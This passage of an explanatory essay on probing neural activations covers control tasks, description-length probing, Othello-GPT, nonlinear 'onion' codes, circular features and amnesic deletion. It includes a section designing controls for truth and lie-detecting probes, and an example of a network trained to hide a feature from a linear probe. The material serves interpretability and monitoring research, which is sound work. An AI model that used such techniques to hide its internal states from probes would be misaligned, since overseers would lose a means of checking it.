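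Pimentel and colleagues, who argued on information-theoretic grounds for using the best-performing probe, see nothing wrong with memorisation. They argue that learning a language involves memorising a great deal, including word meanings. They add that the control task is unlike language because it gives each word a single label, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table with no trained weights solves the control task for every word in the training data.

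They propose to alter the activation instead of the labels. A control function c discards part of the activation X, for example everything about the context, and keeps only the word. The gain is the information about the property Y that this step destroys:

G = I(X;Y) − I(c(X);Y) = H(Y|c(X)) − H(Y|X)

Pimentel and colleagues estimate the two uncertainties with two probes. For English parts of speech, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain with fastText vectors, which ignore context, and 0.23 bits remain with BERT's activations. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, the gain is 0.55 bits, or 12%. Belinkov cites a later finding by Zhu and Rudzicz that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe. Control functions are still easier to adapt to new problems,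 because the researcher can choose which cue c keeps.

### A selective probe can still do the network's work

Neither control shows whether the probe learned the task by itself in the toy example, where an activation carries two facts, a and b, and the probe decodes whether they agree. Suppose the activation also uses 100 additional dimensions to identify the current word, and there are 100,000 equally common words. The control task randomly assigns each word a "yes" or "no".

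An MLP probe with two hidden units has 209 adjustable weights here, too few to store 100,000 random answers, so its accuracy on the control task stays close to 50%. But two units are enough to compare a with b, so the probe decodes their agreement perfectly. Its selectivity is above 40 points, out of a possible 50. A linear probe is right about agreement at most 75% of the time, so its selectivity is at most about 25 points. A researcher who picked the more selective probe would pick the MLP, even though it did the comparison itself.

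Control functions also fail to detect when the probe, rather than the network, compares the two facts. If c keeps only a, 1 bit of uncertainty remains about whether the facts agree. The full activation removes that uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit even though the network never compared the facts. A probe needs many weights to memorise many arbitrary labels but very few to compute a rule such as exclusive-or, so shrinking it until it can no longer memorise does not stop it from combining features.

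Hewitt and Liang may have observed a probe combining features that ELMo itself had not combined. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", their MLP probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP found signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, and combined them into a category that ELMo had not assigned. Pimentel and colleagues would instead expect a simpler probe to mislead researchers more often, because the MLP was more accurate overall. But higher accuracy doesn't show whether the probe or ELMo combined the features.

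### Measuring the probe's effort

Selectivity depends heavily on choices such as the size of the hidden layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) avoids much of this dependence by measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the bits needed for the labels, but Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to send it count towards the total.

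In the online version of the method, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first small block of labels without any compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. For K possible labels, and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the description length is

L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of block i+1 | their activations)

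where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. The total is small when the probe learns the task from few examples. A second version, the variational code, charges directly for the precision with which Alice has to specify the probe's weights.

On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The variational description lengths differed much more, at 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones. On ELMo's word vectors, before any processing of context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had a longer description length, 267 kilobits against 163. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags,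 and 272 and 260 for random ones.

Description length detects memorisation without a search for the right probe size. However, it misses a probe that compares a with b itself, because a rule that needs two hidden units has a short description and is quick to learn.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (*Pareto Probing*, 2020) add that the description length depends on assumptions about which weights are likely, which a researcher could choose to favour a particular probe. They prefer to train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. The useful probes form a Pareto frontier, where no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe fits its training data after the labels are shuffled separately for every occurrence of a word.

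The frontier shows why a probe's simplicity is not enough on its own. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear tagging probes at every level of complexity were more accurate with context-free codes that do little more than identify the word than with BERT. In English, looking up the tag each word had in training gives 86% accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that such tasks are too easy, and turn to predicting whole syntax trees. On that task, BERT beat fastText in English, with an area under the frontier of 0.57 against 0.40. For other properties too, a probe's success means more when a lookup of familiar words would fail.

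### Controls in two studies from 2026

*Steerable but Not Decodable* used a control task to decide which successes of an MLP probe to accept. The study tested twelve tasks on each of six language models. In ten of these 72 cases, steering with function vectors worked, but the logit lens could not decode the answer at any layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations, without any training.

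The MLP probe had 1,024 hidden units and was trained to predict the answer's token. A prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. The control was an identical probe trained with the answers shuffled among the inputs. A case counted as recovered if the real probe scored at least 0.10 and beat the control by at least 0.05. The MLP probe recovered five of the ten cases.

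The clearest case was naming a word's first letter on an instruction-tuned Gemma model, where the probe scored 0.912 and the control 0.346. The weakest was naming a country's capital on a Mistral model, where the probe scored 0.118 and the control 0.007. The weakest case rests on very little data. The task had 90 countries, a fifth of which were held out, with eight phrasings for each, so a score of 0.118 is about 17 correct answers out of 144.

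The control also ruled out six apparent successes at naming an object's colour, one for each model. Three of these were among the original ten cases. The real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, but the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by putting all of them in its top ten whatever the object was. The score could therefore hardly distinguish a probe that identified the colour from one that listed them all, and the activations may still encode the object's colour.

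Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control, none of the test inputs appeared in training, so the control probe could not benefit from memorising pairs. Its score reflects what a probe can gain from knowing which answers are common. The control exposed the shortcut on colours, but it gives little evidence of how much the probe could memorise, and none of whether the probe worked out an answer from other features.

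In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) inserted activations from a model's written reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted from each activation whether the insertion would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls to address this problem.

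The first control assigns one random label to each position, so the probe can predict the labels only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes everything else that could predict success. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

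Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from the same question together in either the training or the test set, and they also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. The probes beat chance in both models for 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks. But in Llama, their average advantage over the second control fell from 0.284 within a task to 0.145 across tasks. About half of what the probes had learned beyond position was therefore specific to their training task, which the shuffled labels alone would not have revealed.

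### A control design for truth and lie probes

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A typical truth dataset contains each statement only once, so if a researcher labels the statements at random, a probe that memorises its training labels still cannot predict the held-out ones. Control accuracy will be about 50% for both a linear probe and an enormous MLP. Selectivity, which is real accuracy minus control accuracy, will therefore add no information to the real accuracy.

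The random labels need to be attached to something that recurs across statements. Suppose the statements pair cities with countries in eight different phrasings, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is where you will find Paris". The researcher can give each city–country pair a random label, keep that label in all eight phrasings, train the probe on six phrasings and test it on the other two. High accuracy means the probe can memorise individual pairs, so the real test must use cities absent from training. A second control, modelled on Mehrafarin and Konstas, shuffles the real labels among statements with the same phrasing. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels still beats chance, statements in some phrasings are true more often than in others, and the probe can exploit this.

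Testing the probe on held-out topics is stricter. A probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about chemistry or sport, including phrasings absent from its training data. For a lie probe, the researcher should hold out whole scenarios and ways of inducing lies, because a probe trained on role-play may learn to recognise role-play rather than lying. A probe might also transfer poorly because the network encodes truth differently in different subjects. But until the probe transfers, its accuracy doesn't support a claim about truth in general.

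The researcher should then train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. This network has learned no facts, so if the probe still separates true statements from false ones, it must be using their wording or regularities it learned from the training labels. For a lie probe, the trained model writes the answers and the untrained network processes the same transcripts. A low score on the untrained network is less informative, because random weights can make the text hard to extract. For example, the MLP probe scored 47.9% on the random GPT-2, far below the 86% that a simple lookup achieves on English tags in another dataset.

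A text-only classifier, the baseline described earlier for stored facts, fills this gap. It works like a control function that keeps the words and discards everything the network added. It should use the same training and test split as the probe and be at least as flexible. It could be a small transformer trained from scratch on the same examples. For lie detection, its input must include the full prompt and the answer. If only the lying examples contain an instruction to deceive, the text classifier will be nearly perfect, and we can't use the dataset to measure what the probe adds.

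An MLP probe might reach an AUROC of 0.97 on familiar topics and 0.86 on new ones, while a probe on the untrained network reaches 0.55 and a text classifier reaches 0.83. The text alone accounts for most of the result on new topics, even though the probe does far better than the untrained baseline. The evidence that the network contributed something is the difference between 0.86 and 0.83, and the researcher should check whether it persists across different splits of the topics.

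A probe could pass all of these tests by comparing the recalled city with the stated one, as in the Canberra example. To test whether the probe can make such comparisons, the researcher can train it on an arbitrary comparison. Suppose linear probes can decode whether a city is in Europe and whether the statement is in the past tense. The new label is "yes" when both properties hold or neither does. If the MLP probe decodes this label on held-out cities about as well as it decodes truth, it can decode combinations that the network has no apparent reason to compute. Its success on truth would then be weak evidence that the network had judged the statement.

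## Do networks really store things nonlinearly, or was the probe asked the wrong question?

An MLP probe can decode a property that linear probes miss even when the network stores a closely related property linearly. This happened in the best-known case, a transformer trained on the board game Othello, where the researchers had trained their probes on unsuitable labels. Other networks do store information in ways that new labels can't make linear, but the clearest examples are small networks built for simple tasks.

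### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space. On this view, an activation is roughly a sum

h = f₁·v₁ + f₂·v₂ + … + f_m·v_m

where f_i is the value of feature i (zero when the feature is absent) and v_i is its fixed direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, adopt a distinction between two forms of the hypothesis. The weak form holds that networks encode some concepts linearly, and there is ample evidence for it. The strong form holds that they encode every concept linearly. Only the strong form would justify treating a linear probe's failure as a sign that the network doesn't represent a property.

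One reason to expect linear codes is that networks read activations through weighted sums. A neuron with weights w receives

w·h = f₁(w·v₁) + f₂(w·v₂) + … + f_m(w·v_m)

If w points along v₁ and is nearly perpendicular to the other directions, the neuron receives f₁ with little interference. Attention heads also begin by multiplying activations by matrices, which computes many weighted sums at once. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest that linear features may emerge because matrix multiplication lets each neuron easily extract a different subset of them.

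Linear codes can also store many features. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store many more than d features if few are active at once. This arrangement, called superposition, causes the interference described earlier.

Both reasons concern features that are useful to the network. They don't imply that it will have a direction for every property a researcher might label.

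*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists studies that found linear codes for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks. It also describes a network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. A useful first step is to work out whether each pair matches, the same kind of comparison as in the toy example. Researchers found these intermediate results after only rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. So a network that needs a comparison for a later step can store the result linearly.

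### Othello-GPT and its board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the moves played so far. Its input was a list of squares, such as "A4", with no information about the rules, the board or the discs' colours.

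After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen, so memorising whole games cannot explain its performance.

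They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the error at each probe's best layer. Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| MLP | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The MLP probe could not decode the board from an untrained network's activations, even though those activations preserve some information about the moves. Its success on the trained network therefore depended on something that network had learned.

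To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations through the probe. Training a probe normally adjusts the probe's weights until its output fits the labels. They instead kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activation x until the probe reported a board B′ with one disc changed:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss and α is the step size. They edited the activation at the last move, at layer 4 and again at every later layer, because later layers could otherwise use information from the original board.

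If the model used the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues counted as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. Over 1,000 test cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On 1,000 other boards, which legal play could never produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the model had a representation of the board that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

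### The colours were the wrong labels

Nanda and colleagues used the same trained model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on these labels, compared with at most 75.0% on the colour labels, where the MLP probe reached 98.7%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in an Othello model they trained, with linear accuracies of about 75% on colours and 99.5% on mine and yours.

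Some simple algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let o be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = o · t

A disc is black exactly when ownership (o) and turn (t) agree. This is the toy example with o and t in place of a and b, so an MLP probe can decode colour but a linear probe can't.

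The linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. Discs occupy 47% of squares, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. The linear probes' error rates on colours in the three studies were all close to this, between about 20% and 25%.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer, without using gradient descent. The table shows the average number of errors in the model's predicted moves.

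| Edit | Changing a disc's colour | Removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent through the MLP probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. also found attention heads that attend to only one player's moves, which would help the model track which player owns each disc.

The original MLP probe showed that the model represented the board, and the edits showed that the model used that representation. A researcher who tried only linear probes on colours would have seen an error only a few points below that of an untrained network, and might have concluded that the model had no representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to those of Li and colleagues rather than contradict them.

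But the researchers had misidentified what the probe found. The model tracked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and the probe combined this with whose turn it was to get the disc's colour. The successful edits couldn't reveal this mistake because, when it is Black's turn, making a white disc black is the same change as making it "mine", so both descriptions predict the same legal moves. An edit through a nonlinear probe can therefore work even if the model doesn't use the variable that the probe was trained to predict.

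Whether Othello-GPT "knows" the colour of a disc depends on how broadly we define the word. The model has everything it needs to work out the colour, but doing so would be of little use, because the rules treat the two sides alike. To predict legal moves, it only needs to track which discs belong to the player about to move.

The natural label is not always obvious. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravitational force, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose one neuron's output equals this square. We could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, but the second description fits the model's calculation better.

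There is a simple way to look for better labels. Because t is always +1 or −1, multiplying both sides of c = o·t by t gives

c · t = o

A researcher who suspects that an MLP probe is combining two facts can therefore multiply the probe's label by each yes-or-no property that a linear probe can decode, then train a linear probe to predict each product. In Othello, multiplying colour by turn recovers ownership. A success needs further testing, though, because someone who tries many products may find one that works by chance, and even random ReLU units can make such products linearly decodable.

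Even with good labels, a linear probe can decode information at a layer where the model doesn't use it. In the model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, edits at the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although the linear probe was near its peak accuracy there. They suggest that the model has already used the board by then.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to relying on probes at all, since probes can exploit spurious correlations and don't reveal how a network arranges information overall. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's. They report up to 99% accuracy for maps learned without paired examples, and take this as stronger evidence that the models learn the board's layout. Their method avoids having to choose between labelling pieces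 by colour and by ownership. However, all the models learned from the same lists of moves, so their activations could be similar for reasons unrelated to the board. Experiments that edit a model's activations give more direct evidence that it uses a representation of the board.

### Codes that new labels do not make linear

Csordás and colleagues found a clearer case of nonlinear storage. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store what they have read in a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30. The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, so that one could replace the third symbol, for example, without changing the others.

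The larger networks did have such subspaces, but the smallest ones did not. The small networks give each symbol one direction wherever it occurs, and indicate its position by the size of the vector. In simplified form, the final activation is

h = s₁·e(x₁) + s₂·e(x₂) + … + s_L·e(x_L)

where e(x_j) is the direction for the symbol at position j, and the scales s₁, s₂, … shrink roughly exponentially. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation. To read it, the network identifies the symbol with the largest scale and outputs it, subtracts its contribution, and then does the same with the next layer.

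A decimal number similarly stores several digits on a single axis, as 0.472 stores 4, 7 and 2. A linear probe can test whether the first digit is at least 5 by checking whether the number is at least 0.5. But it can't test whether the second digit is 7, because numbers with a 7 there are scattered along the axis. One has to remove the first digit before reading the second.

To test three hypotheses about how the network stores a sequence, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace symbols in the stored sequence. The table shows how often the network then output the intended sequence.

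| Size of the network's vector | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbouring symbols | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A shortage of space may explain the pattern. A separate direction for every symbol at every position would take 270 directions, which is a lot to fit into 64 dimensions, whereas the onion code needs only 30. The onion edits also work on the larger networks, even though these have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think the edits can imitate how those networks store symbols closely enough to work.

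Csordás and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes to decode the whole sequence at once from the onion code of a network with 64 dimensions, and both failed. Probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded, and the one designed for the onion code reached 98% accuracy. The network had the information, because it could repeat the sequence. An MLP probe's failure therefore does not prove that a network lacks a property, just as its success does not prove that the network has worked the property out.

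The onion code suits a task in which the network reads symbols back in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues doubt that it could serve as general-purpose storage. They did not test transformers, but they suggest that language models may face similar pressure to compress, since they have to represent an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream.

The relabelling trick also fails to make the "country" feature in BlueDot's puzzle linear. This feature lies near the middle of the food axis. If we multiply the country label by the food label, the product changes along the axis from +1 to −1, back to +1, and then to −1 again, so no single threshold can separate the +1 bands from the −1 bands.

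A quadratic probe is a good way to identify a code like this, because its weights are easier to interpret than an MLP's. It computes

s(h) = h·Ah + w·h + c

where A is a symmetric matrix. Fitted to the eight directions along which the puzzle's activations vary most, such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.973. Any symmetric matrix can be split into separate axes, each with its own strength. The strongest axis of A predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.944 by itself, and it pointed in nearly the same direction as the linear probe for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. This turned a vague finding, that some nonlinear probe works, into a specific claim about where and how the network stores the feature.

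Training can also make a feature unreadable to a linear probe. One person who solved the puzzle later trained a new version of the network together with a linear classifier, which was trained to read "country" from two of the network's dimensions. The network was rewarded for making this classifier fail while still identifying countries in its output. After training, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.519 and an MLP probe 0.974, and the network still detected all eight features with at least 94.9% accuracy. The texts that mentioned a country formed two clumps with the other texts between them.

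These networks show that nonlinear storage is possible, but not that it is common. BlueDot built its puzzle around a feature that is stored nonlinearly, and the second network was trained to hide a feature.

### Circles are not necessarily nonlinear

Researchers often cite circular features as exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. In both models they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another. Edits to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

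Engels and colleagues define a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into simpler parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might split into two independent features, and dog breeds might split into features that never occur together. The circle of weekdays doesn't split either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other.

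A feature can need two dimensions and still be linear. Number the days from 0 to 6 and place day k at the angle θ_k = 2πk/7:

h = cos(θ_k)·u + sin(θ_k)·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. To detect day 2, a linear probe can use the weights w = cos(θ₂)·u + sin(θ₂)·v. Its score is then

w·h = cos(θ_k − θ₂)

which is 1 for day 2 and at most 0.62 for any other day. A threshold of 0.8 identifies the day perfectly, and the same method works for every other day. One direction isn't enough to represent the whole week, but weighted sums can recover both coordinates.

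Nonlinear probes can still beat linear ones here on some questions. A linear probe divides the circle with a straight line, so it can pick out only days that are next to each other. It can detect the weekend, but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". An MLP probe could easily detect that set, but this wouldn't mean that the model had any representation of it, nonlinear or otherwise.

An earlier version of the paper was titled "Not all language model features are linear", which prompted a debate about this distinction. Engels and colleagues now say that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, though not along one line. If the linear representation hypothesis allows subspaces as well as single directions, the circles are consistent with it.

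Other features appear to form curves and surfaces, which researchers call manifolds. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites reports of numbers arranged along a helix and of colours arranged much as people perceive them. As with the circle, a linear probe can read the coordinates of the space that contains the curve, but computing how far along the curve a point lies may take a nonlinear function.

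Some points on such a curve may also have no meaning to the model. Gupta and colleagues tested this for the weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps and measured how the model's later computation changed. It changed little near each of the seven days and quickly between them. This suggests seven separate states arranged in a ring rather than a continuous range of values.

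Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early or late time shifts a weekday's activation toward the neighbouring day, as expected if the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues also found these shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. A probe trained to decode the time from the circle might therefore have some success without decoding what the model uses.

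### Evidence from pretrained models

The onion networks and the puzzle classifier are tiny compared with the language models whose beliefs people want to read. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, looked for nonlinear codes in 25 pretrained models. They trained classifiers to predict a word's dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense) from its activation. In most cases, linear classifiers predicted inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at all layers, and MLPs did no better. The linear classifiers' accuracy on dictionary forms fell with depth, in one model from about 90% to 30%, and Li and Subramani report that the MLPs' accuracy fell less. They conclude that models store word identity more nonlinearly in deeper layers.

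A comparison across six languages gives mixed evidence that models store word identity nonlinearly. The linear classifier was more accurate than the MLP at identifying dictionary forms in every family of models, by 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap narrowed in later layers, but a narrower gap is not evidence of a nonlinear code. The MLP may also have been a poor test, since it had only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of words. Selectivity was close to zero, meaning that the classifiers did about as well on random labels. The results do show that word identity becomes harder to read with a weighted sum in later layers. Nonlinear storage is one possible reason. Another is that the models keep less usable information about the current word as they compute a prediction of the next one.

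Sometimes even a more flexible probe recovers almost nothing. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* tests whether the text encoder of CLIP, which matches images with captions, registers a change of one spatial word in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath". Each probe's score is its accuracy at identifying the new word, minus chance accuracy. On the last layer's summary of the whole caption, a linear probe scored 0.066 and an MLP probe 0.086, both far below the word-count baseline of 0.359.

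Reading from a different position helped far more than using a more flexible probe. A linear probe at the spatial word itself scored 0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938. This shows that the word is identifiable there, but not that CLIP represents which object is where. The result does suggest that most of the usable information disappears when CLIP combines the caption into one vector. The final activation might still determine the caption, but in a form that neither probe could use.

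Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation of a variable in its computations. The newer results on weekdays and spatial relations don't provide one, because the weekdays lie in a plane and, in CLIP, the MLP probe found little more than the linear one. Li and Subramani's study doesn't either, because they did not test whether changing a nonlinear code for a word would change a model's output.

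The lack of examples is only moderate evidence that language models don't use nonlinear codes, because most researchers have not looked for them. Csordás and colleagues point out that the standard methods for editing activations work on directions and subspaces, so they can find only linear variables. Their own linear edits failed on networks that could still do the task, which led them to design a nonlinear edit and discover the onion code. To show that a language model uses a nonlinear code, researchers would need a similar edit and would have to rule out a relabelling like the one that made Othello-GPT's board linear.

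## How can one test whether the model uses what the probe reads?

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change the model's activations and measure the effect on its output. They can delete the property and see how much worse the model performs, or replace the property's value with one from another input and check whether the output changes to match. Both tests are easiest to interpret when a linear probe can decode the property. When only a nonlinear probe can, deletion tends to remove too little or too much, and a replacement method flexible enough to reach the property may perform some of the computation that researchers then attribute to the model.

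### Probe accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour

If models rely on the syntax that probes find in their activations, one might expect models with better probe scores to have better grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to recover each sentence's syntax tree and scored each probe by the share of the trees' links it got right. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model is correct if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

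None of the three kinds of syntax probe had a statistically significant relation to BLiMP accuracy across the models. For the most widely used kind, the fit was close to zero (adjusted R² = 0.049, p = 0.117). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relation, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect this was spurious. Their control probe, trained on word meanings, also predicted how well models handled irregular word forms, which should be unrelated to word meaning.

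They then checked individual sentences in four difficult sets to see whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb. In three of the sets, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded where the other failed in 40% to 60% of cases.

Comparing models does not show whether any one of them uses syntax, because all 32 might rely on syntax trees to a similar degree and differ on BLiMP for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues also used only linear probes and did not edit any activations. But their results mean that a high probe score can't replace a test of whether a model uses what the probe reads.

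A probe can also decode a property that the model doesn't need. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

### Deleting a property

Elazar and colleagues proposed to delete a property from a model's activations and measure the damage. They call this amnesic probing. To delete the property they use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which begins by training a linear classifier to decode it. For a classifier with a single weight vector w, INLP then removes the part of each activation that lies along w:

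h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

The classifier can no longer tell any activations apart, because w·h′ is always zero. A new classifier may still decode the property from another direction, so INLP repeats the procedure until a new classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

Removing so many directions could harm a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also remove an equal number of random directions and compare the damage. As a second control, they restore the property by attaching a vector that encodes the correct label and retraining the later part of the model. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

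The experiment used BERT's final layer to predict words that were visible in its input, which it does with 94% accuracy when nothing has been deleted.

| Deleted property | Linear probe's accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
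| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity label | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% from always guessing the most common label, yet deleting the boundary information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's importance to the model (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, so the phrase-boundary result is more convincing evidence.

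The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret. Deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little information of any kind, and giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, compared with at least 92.7% for the other five properties.

A property that seems unused may also matter in another setting or layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for removing random directions. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the final one.

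### Why deletion is harder when the code is nonlinear

INLP stops when linear classifiers fail. In the toy example, logistic regression cannot decode whether the facts a and b agree. A version of INLP that uses logistic regression would therefore delete nothing, and the model's performance wouldn't change. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the comparison, even if the next layer computes and relies on it.

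A model can use information that a linear probe decodes only at chance. This is true of the "country" feature in BlueDot's puzzle, which the small network has to use to produce its output. Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model cannot use information a probe fails to decode above chance is therefore wrong for linear probes.

Deleting the agreement completely causes the opposite problem. If the activation still contained both a and b, a probe could decode whether they agree, so a deletion that defeats probes of any kind must destroy at least one of the two bits. Suppose it destroys b, keeps a, and the model needs b for something unrelated to the comparison. The model's performance falls, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it was using the comparison.

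The control that gives the property back would not catch this mistake, because retrained layers that receive a and whether a equals b can compute b. Performance would then recover, which would seem to confirm that only the agreement was missing.

In practice, nonlinear deletion is often incomplete. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to delete gender from GloVe, a set of fixed word embeddings. They used a kernel, a function that compares two vectors as if it had first computed many nonlinear features of each, such as products of a vector's entries. They removed one direction from the space of these features, then trained an MLP to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors.

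Before the deletion, classifiers with every kernel decoded gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel that had guided the deletion averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 97%, whichever kernel had guided the deletion. After deletion with a polynomial kernel, even a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%. A transformer's later layers contain MLPs, so if an MLP probe can still decode a property after the deletion, the model may not have lost it.

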